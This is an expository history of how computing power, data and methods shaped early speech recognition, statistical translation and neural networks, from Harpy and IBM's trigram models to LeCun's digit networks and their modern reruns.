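Hearsay-II was a set of separate programs called knowledge sources. One divided the sound into segments, others proposed syllables and words, and others checked words against the sound or fitted them into phrases. They communicated only through a shared store, the blackboard, where each could post a guess or build on another's. For one sentence, the blackboard might hold "till Bob rings", "tell Bob rings", "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings" as competing guesses. A scheduler estimated which waiting step was most promising and ran it first. In one experiment, this gave a 29% error rate, against 48% when every waiting step ran in turn, and took less than half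 the time.

Harpy, which the doctoral student Bruce Lowerre developed, did most of its thinking in advance. It worked as follows:

1. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the pronunciations of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words blend into one network. Each path through the network was one way of saying one permitted sentence.
2. For each segment of sound, Harpy extended every surviving path to the next points in the network and added a score for how well each point matched.
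3. It dropped every path whose score was too far below the best one.
4. At the end of the sentence, it chose the best complete path.

Step 3 is now called beam search. The network for 1,011 words had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10, but Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the points at each step.

The table gives the results at the official end of the programme, along with those of two competitors: HWIM, from the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, and a system from the System Development Corporation (SDC). A semantic error means the program got the wrong request from the sentence. Misrecognized words did not count as errors if the request was still correct.

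| System | Semantic errors | Million instructions per second of speech | Test sentences | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 184 | 5 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% (simpler grammar), 26% (harder grammar) | 85 | 22 | 1 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 124 | 3 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 54 | 1 |

On a 1-MIPS computer, a typical 2.6-second test sentence would have taken Harpy a little over a minute and Hearsay-II nearly four minutes. Only Harpy clearly met DARPA's goals. The accuracy gap between the two CMU systems on the simpler grammar is less certain than it looks, because 9% of 22 sentences is only two sentences. HWIM and SDC's system worked on different tasks, travel planning and data retrieval, so their error rates are hard to compare with those of the CMU systems.

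Erman and colleagues gave three reasons for Harpy's better accuracy. Because each step took little computation, Harpy could keep considering doubtful paths for longer and was less likely to discard the right one. It also had better rules for the boundaries between words, by historical accident. Finally, its builders had tested and tuned it much more, partly because each test run took less computation. So a method that uses a slow computer efficiently can improve the program's performance and also let its builders run more experiments.

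Harpy drew heavily on Dragon, a system that James Baker, another CMU student, demonstrated in 1974. Dragon also used a single network, but it assigned probabilities to the paths and searched all of them. In *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Baker (1975) reported that Dragon got 49% of sentences entirely right and that its running time grew in proportion to the size of the network. By his formula, a network as big as Harpy's would have taken about 1,000 seconds for each second of speech. Beam search eliminated most of that computing time on the same kind of computer, but it no longer guaranteed finding the best path.

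Memory use was harder to reduce. Harpy used all 256K words of memory that a PDP-10 program could address. Reddy wrote that the design did not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words, though he did not think the problem was insurmountable. His group was already testing a version that kept the network on disk. Erman and colleagues noted that memory was getting cheaper, but expected trouble fitting more complex kinds of knowledge into one network. In the following years, speech researchers mostly followed Dragon and Harpy, while builders of expert systems and planning programs borrowed Hearsay-II's blackboard.

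### IBM's formula for speech

IBM started its own speech group in 1972, for an unusual reason. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for every purpose, which would leave it with nothing to sell. Someone suggested that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group that summer, was a specialist in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He and his colleagues treated speech as such a message. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, the mouth and the microphone turn it into a sound A, and the computer has to work out which W was most likely to have produced A. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

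best W = the W that makes P(A | W) × P(W) largest

P(A | W) is the probability that someone who says W will produce the sound A. IBM called the part of the program that estimates this probability the acoustic model. The language model estimates P(W), the probability that anyone would say W. If "till Bob brings" and "tell Bob brings" fit a recording equally well, the program chooses the phrase with the higher P(W).

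The group used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model, as Baker had. A hidden Markov model of a word is a chain of states that roughly correspond to stages in pronouncing it. Every hundredth of a second, the model stays in its current state or moves to the next, and outputs one of 200 standard sounds. It may stay in one state for a long time if the speaker is slow. Each move and each sound has a probability. The states are called hidden because the computer observes only the sounds. A procedure that the mathematician Leonard Baum and others had worked out uses recordings and their transcripts to adjust all the probabilities step by step to fit the recordings better, without anyone having to mark where each sound begins.

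The language model was more difficult. The group's linguist, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. At the suggestion of John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, the group instead assumed that the probability of a word depends only on the two words before it. The program can then estimate that probability just by counting word triples, or trigrams. If "the prime" occurs 100 times in a collection of text and "minister" follows it 80 times, the estimated probability of "minister" after "the prime" is 0.8.

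### Eight trillion triples

IBM's recogniser reached a vocabulary of 20,000 words in the later 1980s, which allows 20,000³ = 8 × 10^12 three-word sequences. At four bytes per sequence, a complete table would take 32 terabytes, about 27 million times the memory that a PDP-10 program could address. Like the full probability table for 30 medical findings, it was far too large to store.

More memory would not have helped much, though, because nobody had enough text to fill the table. A text of 100 million words cannot contain more than 100 million different triples. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports 75,349,888 different triples in the collection that IBM used for its translation system in the 1990s, of which 53,737,350 occurred only once. IBM's group could therefore store only the triples it had seen, which made the table small enough to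 fit on a disk.

That left the triples that a speaker might use but the text did not contain. A plain count gives them a probability of zero, so the program could never recognise them. Jelinek's group mixed three estimates:

P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) = λ₃ × (triple estimate) + λ₂ × (pair estimate) + λ₁ × (single-word estimate)

The three weights add up to 1, and the program chooses them to suit the data. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a triple has never occurred, but its last word follows the middle one 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all text, the estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061. This technique, called smoothing, gives the unseen triple a small probability instead of zero.

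Electronic text was scarce, and the group spent years looking for it. Brown and Mercer, two of its members, recalled in their 2013 talk *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* that typists first copied out about a million words of children's books, but the books' vocabulary proved too large. The first usable collection was 1.5 million words of laser patents. The group later obtained 20 million words of news reports, 60 million from a publisher of books for the blind, and about 100 million from depositions that IBM had digitised to defend itself in an antitrust case.

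The group had promised its managers real-time recognition by 1984 and delivered it with Tangora, a 5,000-word system named after a champion typist. The system ran on several array processors, machines built for fast arithmetic. Speakers still had to pause between words and train the system on their own voices. The statistical approach also needed shortcuts like Harpy's. For example, the group wanted to model each basic sound separately for every pair of neighbouring sounds. With about 50 basic sounds, that meant 125,000 models, too many to run or to estimate, so a program grouped similar contexts into classes.

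### Why speech researchers changed sides

Many linguists and AI researchers objected to the statistical method for reasons unrelated to computers. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order had presumably never occurred, so a statistical model would have to reject both, although only the first is grammatical. Liberman notes that this is false of statistical models in general. Part of the reason is that smoothing can give a new sequence a probability above zero. In 1969 Chomsky called the "probability of a sentence" an entirely useless notion, and *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) says most experts in language processing and AI agreed with him. Liberman remembers a student in the late 1970s quoting a professor at MIT's AI laboratory: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

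IBM's results, and the courses the group taught on its methods in 1980, 1983 and 1986, weakened that consensus. DARPA then changed its approach in 1986, when Charles Wayne started a speech programme in which every group trained its system on the same recordings and took the same automatically scored test. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the tests produced the definite findings that Pierce had said the field lacked, and they made it hard to defend a method that kept scoring worse than others. By 1988 CMU, which had built Hearsay-II, was using hidden Markov models too. Its Sphinx system recognised about 1,000 words of continuous speech in real time, from speakers it had not heard before, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*.

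### Translation from the records of a parliament

In 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician and science administrator, proposed using statistics to translate. Researchers soon gave up the idea, and for decades the builders of translation programs wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) argued that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of text in electronic form, not the theoretical objections to Weaver's proposal. The IBM group wrote that computers were by then about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950.

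The text came from the Canadian parliament, which by law publishes its proceedings in English and French. Cocke heard about the electronic version from a stranger on a plane. The group obtained about 100 million words in each language and extracted some three million pairs of matching sentences. It then applied the speech formula to translation: for a French sentence F, find the English sentence E that makes P(F | E) × P(E) largest. P(E) comes from a language model like the one for speech. Calculating P(F | E) requires the probability that each English word becomes each French word, but the parliamentary record doesn't mark which words match.

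A version of Baum's procedure solves this. Suppose the text has only two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the car" with "la voiture". The program starts by treating every pairing of words as equally likely, so it splits each French word equally between the two English words in its sentence pair. "The" occurs with "la" twice but with "maison" only once, so after one round "the" produces "la" with a probability of 0.5 and "maison" with 0.25. In the next round the program assigns more of "maison" to "house" than to "the", and the probability that "house" produces "maison" rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Further rounds push the correct pairings towards certainty. On the real text, the program found that the most likely translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

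The group simplified this scheme heavily so that training would finish:

- In the first experiment, the 1990 paper kept only the 9,000 commonest words in each language, used 40,000 of the sentence pairs and limited sentences to 25 words. That still left 81 million probabilities to estimate, one for each pair of words.
- For P(E), it used pairs of words instead of triples.
- Each English word produced its French words without regard to the words around it, so "run" had the same translations before "the program" as before "the race".
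- In the more elaborate models, the program did not add up every possible way of matching the words of two sentences. It found the best one and considered only small changes to it.

Training the later system, Candide, on 2.2 million sentence pairs took about 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on fifteen IBM workstations. A refinement that took context into account was so slow that Berger and colleagues applied it only to the 2,000 most common English words. Early on, translating a ten-word sentence took ten minutes.

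### The "crude force" review

The best-known judgement on this work is an anonymous review of the group's first paper on translation, submitted to COLING, the main international conference on computational linguistics. The reviewer wrote that the statistical approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that "The crude force of computers is not science."

Members of the IBM group reported the quotation. Jelinek printed it in 2009, in the published text of a speech, where he dated the review 1 March 1988 and called it a rejection. But Brown and Mercer, who read out the same passage four years later, said that the conference accepted the paper, and the proceedings confirm this. *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appears in the proceedings of that year's conference in Budapest. The review was therefore one referee's opinion,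 which the organisers overruled.

The paper also gave a referee some grounds for doubt. The project was less than a year old and had no translated sentences to show. The paper described itself as somewhat speculative and called a fuller version of its training method "computationally excessive".

Still, the review treated an untested idea as a refuted one, an error that people often attribute to researchers of this period but that rarely appears in writing. Nobody could have tested Weaver's idea by 1950, because ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, could store only twenty ten-digit numbers, and Baum's procedure did not exist. But the reviewer's stated reason was a belief about what counts as science, and nothing in the quoted passage suggests that the reviewer had tried the method on a small computer and generalised from the result.

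### Candide against Systran

IBM's managers regarded translation as a luxury, and DARPA's money kept the project going. In return, Wayne made the group write down its methods, which led to *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), and enter its system in comparative tests. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, describe the design. In the 1993 version, judges rated how well the English read (fluency) and how much of the original meaning it conveyed (adequacy). The obvious rival for French was Systran, a commercial system whose developers had been writing its dictionaries and rules for more than twenty years. Berger and colleagues give these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

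| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Human translators | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 |

Candide produced smoother English than Systran but lost more of the meaning. Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist and a critic of the project, judged in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994) that Candide had done better than many sceptics expected but had not equalled Systran. That seems fair, though Candide had got this far in about five years.

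Candide was also less purely statistical than its reputation suggests. Robert Mercer typed in the forms of 12,000 French verbs, and the group added bilingual dictionaries, lists of names and rules that rearranged sentences before the statistical processing. Peter Brown later said that the group had never opposed linguistics and simply did not know any.

Faster translation would not have corrected most of Candide's mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that only 5% of its errors occurred because the search had missed the sentence that the formula rated highest. In the rest, the formula gave a bad translation the highest rating. Fixing those errors required better models and better estimates, which depended on more text as well as computing. Brown, Mercer and several colleagues left for a hedge fund between 1993 and the middle of the decade, and their approach took another ten years to dominate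 the field.

### Neural translation in 1997

In 1997, two Spanish groups tried a different kind of learning, using neural networks. In *Recursive Hetero-Associative Memories for Translation*, Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco used two networks, which they tested on small artificial languages. The first read the source sentence one symbol at a time and condensed it into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second turned that list into the translation, again one symbol at a time. In *A Connectionist Approach to Machine Translation*, Asunción Castaño and Francisco Casacuberta trained a single network with a feedback loop to translate simple Spanish sentences into English, with a vocabulary of about thirty words in each language.

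Neither experiment led to a usable translator. Neural networks were generally out of favour by then, and such small-scale work persuaded few people in translation. Wilks had already noted in *Corpora and Machine Translation* (1993) that critics attacked neural network research for its tiny examples. IBM's method, by contrast, could handle real parliamentary debates. Forcada later helped to found Apertium, a free translation system that uses hand-written rules.

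In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google published *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. It followed the same overall plan as Forcada and Ñeco's system, in which one network condenses the sentence and another produces the translation from the condensed version. Their models scored slightly higher than a good statistical system at translating English into French. The researchers trained them on 12 million sentence pairs, with vocabularies of 160,000 English and 80,000 French words. Training each model took about ten days on eight GPUs, the graphics chips on which researchers now train most large models.

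A comparison with Candide suggests that by 1997 there was enough parallel text to train a modest neural translator, but not enough computing power. Google's researchers had between five and six times as many sentence pairs as IBM's, but their neural network used at least 2,000 times as much computation. Based on the network's published size, training it took roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, while IBM's fifteen workstations could have done at most about 10^15 in their 3,600 hours. A good desktop computer of 1997, at 100 million FLOP per second, would have needed about 600 years to train the network.

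Philipp Koehn, a leading researcher in statistical translation, came to a similar conclusion in his 2017 textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation*. He called the 1997 models strikingly similar to current ones and attributed their neglect to the limits of computers at the time. This may be slightly too generous to the old designs, because simple feedback networks tend to lose track of the beginning of a long sentence. The 2014 system used long short-term memory units, which preserve information for longer but were not published until 1997. Another 2014 paper, by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, added attention, which lets the second network look back at individual words of the source. Nobody can say how far computing power alone would have taken the 1997 networks without rerunning them on the data and chips of 2014.

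### Computing power, text and common tests

For the statistical systems, text mattered at least as much as speed. An IBM workstation of the kind that trained Candide was perhaps thirty times as fast as a 1-MIPS computer, so fifteen 1-MIPS computers with enough storage could have done the same training in about ten months. A company like IBM could have afforded that in 1980, although it would have allowed only one full experiment a year, but the necessary text would still have been missing. At the 2013 meeting where Brown and Mercer spoke, Robert Moore said that for twenty years the field had mainly been catching up with the growing supply of electronic text, and that very naive methods had been the most economical way to use it. The chairman, Philip Resnik, found it depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then get a larger improvement by doubling the data.

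The effects of more text and more computing power are hard to separate after 2000, because the same companies had both. Google won DARPA's translation tests for Chinese and Arabic in the mid-2000s, and MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s'il vous plait* attributed its advantage to a huge number of computers and access to translated documents from across the Internet.

The funders' tests also made it easier to compare systems. In 1976 the speech systems had different tasks, grammars and speakers, and even their builders could not say exactly how they compared. With common tests, a group could show that a change had reduced errors by half a percentage point, and others could adopt it. Liberman believes that speech recognition and translation became usable through many such small improvements, without any major breakthrough. Researchers also organised their own public tests, including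 an annual translation contest. Koehn (2025) recalls in *20 Years of WMT* that Systran was still competing against several statistical methods at the second contest, in 2006. The tests probably led researchers to accept the statistical method sooner, and neural networks ten years later, though they can't have made the statistical method itself any better.

Theoretical objections also delayed the adoption of statistical methods, independently of hardware limits. Hidden Markov models ran on a PDP-10 in 1974, but most language specialists ignored them for at least another ten years. These specialists had other questions, and many believed that counting words could not answer them.

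Current speech recognisers use a single neural network, usually a Transformer, to convert sound into text, instead of separate acoustic and language models. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Google began to replace its statistical translator with neural networks in 2016, and general-purpose language models now also translate. Like IBM's trigram model, these language models predict each word from the words before it, but they can use many thousands of earlier words instead of two because they calculate each probability from learned weights and don't need a table of word sequences.

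## Neural networks: small models in the 1980s and rejection in the 1990s

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The program finds the weights from examples, so nobody writes rules for the task. Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970 and again in the 1990s. Léon Bottou, who studied both neural networks and their main rivals at Bell Laboratories, wrote that the field "died again" after its revival in the 1980s and returned two decades later as deep learning (Bottou (2017), *Foreword* to a reissue of the book *Perceptrons*).

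The networks of the 1980s resemble current ones closely enough that researchers can run the old experiments on new computers. Nobody seems to have done this for the neural translators of 1997, but there are two good reruns of experiments on recognizing handwritten digits.

### Networks with one layer and with two

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, has one layer of adjustable weights. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a machine cannot detect whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. To do so with weights a and b and threshold t, it would have to output no when both inputs are 0, so t would have to be at least 0. It would also have to output yes when only one input is 1, so a and b would each have to be greater than t. But since t is at least 0, a + b would then also be greater than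 t, and the machine would wrongly output yes when both inputs are 1.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved more general limits. For example, however fast the computer, a perceptron cannot tell whether all the parts of a figure are connected if each piece of evidence it uses comes from a small area of the picture.

A second layer solves the two-input problem. One hidden unit turns on when at least one input is 1, another turns on unless both are 1, and the output unit turns on when both hidden units are on. In the 1960s, though, researchers had no good general way to find the weights of hidden units from examples.

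### Backpropagation in a small network

Backpropagation does this. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. As an example, a network has one input, two hidden units A and B, and one output. The weights into A and B are both 0, and the weights from A and B to the output are 2 and −1. The input and the correct output are both 1.

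1. Run the network forwards. A and B each receive 1 × 0 = 0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this into 0.5. The output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. Subtract the correct answer from the output. The error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
3. For each weight into the output, multiply the error by the number that came through that connection. This gives −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for both weights.
4. Pass the error back to the hidden units. Each unit's share is the error, times the unit's outgoing weight, times the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 here. A's share is −0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.25, and B's is −0.5 × −1 × 0.25 = 0.125.
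5. For the weights into A and B, multiply each share by the input, which is 1.
6. Move every weight a little in the opposite direction to its number. With a step size of 0.4, the weights into the output become 2.1 and −0.9, and the weights into A and B become 0.1 and −0.05.

The network's output has moved from 0.5 to 0.66, closer to 1. The program repeats these steps for many examples. The numbers from steps 3 and 5 are together called the gradient, which measures how fast half the squared error rises as each weight rises.

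Backpropagation also takes far less computing than changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to see whether the error falls. For a network with 10,000 weights, that method would need 10,000 runs for each example, while backpropagation finds the whole gradient with about as much computing as three runs.

### Minsky and Papert's doubt about scale

One network demonstrated in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that revived the field, learned the two-input problem after 2,232 training steps. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) asked whether it was more striking that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

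He and Minsky had added a chapter to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, and his essay repeats its main warning. The new theories of neural networks "might be built on quicksand", because they relied on toy-sized problems and no analysis showed that the networks would still perform well at a realistic size. This was consistent with what they had written in 1969, that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that larger systems or longer runs usually didn't help much. In theory, too, the resources a perceptron needed could grow very fast with the size of the problem. To test whether a figure is connected on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron needs pieces of evidence that each depend on many hundreds of points.

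Papert also denied that better computers explained the revival. He wrote that the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and that researchers could have done them in 1970 "with ease". He was clearly right about the two-input problem. Training that network takes perhaps five million instructions, or a few seconds at 1 MIPS. Researchers in 1970 had good enough computers for a demonstration of this size but lacked the training procedure.

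Small demonstrations could not show whether larger networks would work, and Minsky and Papert were right that this evidence was missing. But Papert went beyond the evidence when he wrote that networks "scale very badly", because the theorems in their book mainly covered machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Finding out whether networks with hidden layers also scaled badly required training large ones, which needed better computers.

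### LeCun's digit reader

By the end of the 1980s, researchers were training neural networks for practical tasks, including steering experimental vehicles. At Bell Laboratories, LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read digits from American mail (*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, 1989). The network had 9,760 adjustable weights and read images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training it with 23 passes through 7,291 digits took three days on a Sun-4/260, a fast workstation for its time, rated at about 10 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer would have needed about a month. The network misread 5.0% of 2,007 new digits. In a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), the group reduced the error rate to 1% by letting the program reject the most doubtful digits, about 9% of the total.

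The network's first hidden layer had 768 units, in 12 sheets of 8 by 8. LeCun connected each unit to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which gave the layer about 20,000 connections. Connecting each unit to all 256 pixels would have required about 197,000. He also made all the units in a sheet use the same 25 weights, so that each sheet detected one feature, such as a short vertical stroke, everywhere in the image. A network of this type is called convolutional.

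| Design choice | Effect on computing | Assumption about images |
|---|---|---|
| Images of only 16 by 16 pixels | Few inputs to process | None, and some detail is lost |
| Each unit sees a 5-by-5 patch | About a tenth of the connections in the first layer | Neighbouring pixels form meaningful features |
| Units in a sheet share weights | No fewer multiplications, but less memory | A feature looks the same wherever it occurs |
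| The first two layers each halve the resolution | A quarter as many units per sheet | The exact position of a feature matters little |
| Each sheet in the second layer uses 8 of the first layer's 12 | A third fewer connections between these layers | None |

Hardware limits explain weight sharing less than any other feature of the network. Every unit still multiplies its 25 pixels by 25 weights, so the arithmetic takes as long as it would without sharing. But sharing cuts the number of adjustable weights in the first layer from about 20,000 to 1,068, and a network with fewer adjustable weights can learn from fewer examples. LeCun and his colleagues presented their constraints mainly as a way to help the network generalise to new digits. Minsky and Papert had written in 1969 that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure", and LeCun's success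 fits that claim well.

LeCun's group also left an unusually clear record of ruling out a design because of hardware. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 paper by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, described LeNet 5, a convolutional network with 60,000 adjustable weights. Five years earlier, they wrote, a network this complex would have taken several months to train and needed more data than they had, and "was therefore not even considered". They were right that it had not been feasible then, and they trained LeNet 5 as soon as they had a computer that could do it in about three weeks.

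### Neural chips

Some companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks. Intel introduced one in 1989 that had 64 units and about 10,000 weights, which it represented as electrical charges. Bell Laboratories made its own chips, and LeCun and colleagues mention a board, designed with their networks in mind, that read 1,000 characters a second. That was about 15 times as fast as a Sparc 10, a good Sun workstation of the early 1990s, which needed 0.015 seconds per digit for their smallest convolutional network.

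That advantage was too small to last. If workstations doubled in speed every year, as Moravec estimated for the 1990s, they would catch up in four years. The chips were also better at running networks than at training them. A finished network works well with imprecise weights, but training consists of many tiny corrections, which imprecise weights cannot record. Since researchers mostly needed faster training, the chips did little to change which networks they could try. None found a large market, and most were gone by the end of the decade.

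### Support vector machines

The main rival to neural networks in the 1990s also came from Bell Laboratories. Vladimir Vapnik, Corinna Cortes and others there developed the support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two groups of examples. Many lines may separate two groups of points on a sheet of paper, and this method picks the one with the widest empty strip around it. If xᵢ is an example, written as a list of numbers, and yᵢ is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, the program looks for the weights w and the constant b that

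make |w|² as small as possible, while yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

The strip is 2/|w| wide, so a smaller |w| makes it wider. A later version, the soft margin classifier, lets some examples break the condition, with a penalty.

A straight boundary is too simple to separate digits. The program could use products of several pixels as extra inputs, but an image of 20 by 20 pixels has about 1.1 billion different products of four pixels. The support vector machine avoids listing them because it only needs to compare images two at a time. Raising the dot product of two images, x · z, to the fourth power gives the same result as comparing their full lists of products, and takes about 400 multiplications instead of a billion. As with backpropagation, better mathematics made possible a calculation that computers of the time could not have done by brute force.

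The 1995 comparison, which Vapnik and Cortes wrote with LeCun, trained both kinds of program on 60,000 digits and tested them on 10,000 others. The digits came from MNIST, a data set the group had assembled from American government collections. The times are for a Sparc 10.

| Program | Test error | Training time (days) | Time per digit (seconds) | Memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer | 1.6% | 7 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
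| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 3 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Soft margin classifier | 1.1% | 10 | 2 | 11 |

The best result in the study, 0.7%, came from three copies of LeNet 4 voting together. The convolutional networks were slightly more accurate than the support vector machine and, once trained, at least fifty times as fast. By 1998 a system built around one of these networks was reading several million bank cheques a day. Accuracy on digits therefore can't explain why so many researchers switched to support vector machines.

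Researchers had other good reasons to prefer support vector machines. The method matched LeNet 4 without any built-in information about images. LeCun and colleagues pointed out that it would do just as well if the pixels in every image were scrambled in the same way. A researcher with a few hundred medical records, and no idea how to design a network for them, could expect a good result at the first attempt. Small data sets were typical at the time, and they also limited the computing required, because the method compares examples in pairs and 60,000 examples make 1.8 billion pairs.

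The support vector machine also had a clearer theory. Its search problem has a single lowest point, like a bowl, so every correct program finds the same best answer. This guarantee applies only to the comparison formula the researcher has chosen, and another formula may work much better. A network's error, by contrast, has many valleys, and researchers feared that training would end in a poor one. They also expected a network with more weights than examples to memorise its training data. The ordinary network in the table had about 123,000 weights, twice the number of training digits, and LeCun and his colleagues called its low error rate "somewhat of a mystery".

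The fear that training would get stuck in poor valleys turned out to be largely mistaken for big networks. Anna Choromanska and colleagues reported in 2014 that small networks do sometimes get stuck in bad solutions, but that the risk falls quickly as networks grow. Researchers in the 1990s could train only small networks, so in this case limited hardware probably did help turn an observation about small networks into a belief about all of them.

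### Vanishing gradients

Networks with many layers had a more serious problem, which Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed in his 1991 thesis. Step 4 of backpropagation multiplies the error by a weight and by the slope of the logistic function every time it passes back through a layer. That slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, after ten layers the error has shrunk to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, and the earliest layers hardly learn. Large weights can instead make the error grow out of control.

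A faster computer helps little. It can take more training steps in the same time, but every five extra layers shrink the signal about a thousandfold, so a computer a thousand times as fast can train a network only five layers deeper.

The remedies that worked were changes of method. Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, designed the long short-term memory unit so that error signals could pass through many steps without fading. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, describes his 1991 system as the first very deep learner. He pretrained its levels on unlabeled data, an approach that Hinton's group popularized for other networks in 2006. A simpler remedy is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, and it takes less computing than the logistic function, so any computer of 1991 could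 have run it.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

By the 2000s, researchers commonly believed that ordinary backpropagation could train deep networks well only if they had few adjustable weights, as LeCun's did, or had been pretrained. Cireșan, Meier and colleagues suspected in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) that other deep networks only needed more training. Testing this on ordinary processors was "next to impossible", they wrote, so they used a graphics card.

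"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) used almost none of the newer techniques. Its networks had no shared weights and no pretraining, and their units used an S-shaped function of the kind standard in the 1980s. The largest network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, about a hundred times as many as a typical network of 1995. It trained on the MNIST digits for almost five days. Before each pass, the program slightly stretched, rotated and bent every digit, so the network never trained on exactly the same image twice.

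The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits (0.35%), a record at the time. A network with nine hidden layers got 0.44% wrong. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), a follow-up by the same group, reported that GPUs trained such networks more than 50 times as fast as standard processors, and that training one network took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. LeCun's 1989 workstation processed about 42,000 connections a second during training. At that speed, 10¹⁵ updates would take more than 700 years.

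This is close to an ideal rerun, and it shows that many researchers had mistaken "too slow on our computers" for "does not work". Vanishing gradients were a real problem, but long training was enough to overcome them at this depth and with units whose slope is close to 1 near the middle of their range.

Only part of the improvement since 1995 depended on the graphics card. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.7% with one hidden layer of 800 units and artificially bent digits. The fall from 1.6% to 0.7% therefore required only a moderately larger network, altered images and some changes in training. The further fall to 0.35% took a much bigger network and a GPU.

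### LeCun's experiment repeated in 2022

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used as many training and test images as the 1989 paper did. He had to guess some details that the paper leaves out. Training took 90 seconds on a fanless laptop, about 3,000 times as fast as in 1989. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turns the experiment into an exercise for students.

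Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another, without making the network slower to use:

| Version | Training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 | 4.1% |
| + a modern output layer and error measure | 7,291 | 87 | 4.4% |
| + a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 72 | 3.6% |
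| + training images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 | 2.2% |
| + dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 32 | 1.6% |
| The copy with more data and none of these changes | 50,000 | 54 | 2.7% |
| More data and all the changes | 50,000 | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. The final version trained on 7,291 digits needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23. Karpathy estimated that LeCun's Sun workstation would have taken almost 12 days to train it. LeCun could have waited that long, so he lacked the ideas for these improvements, not the computing power.

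The original digits would probably have allowed a smaller improvement. LeCun and colleagues wrote that an automatic program had badly cut out about 2% of the digits in their postal test set, and that many of these were unreadable or apparently mislabelled. An error rate of 1.6% may have been impossible on that test with any method.

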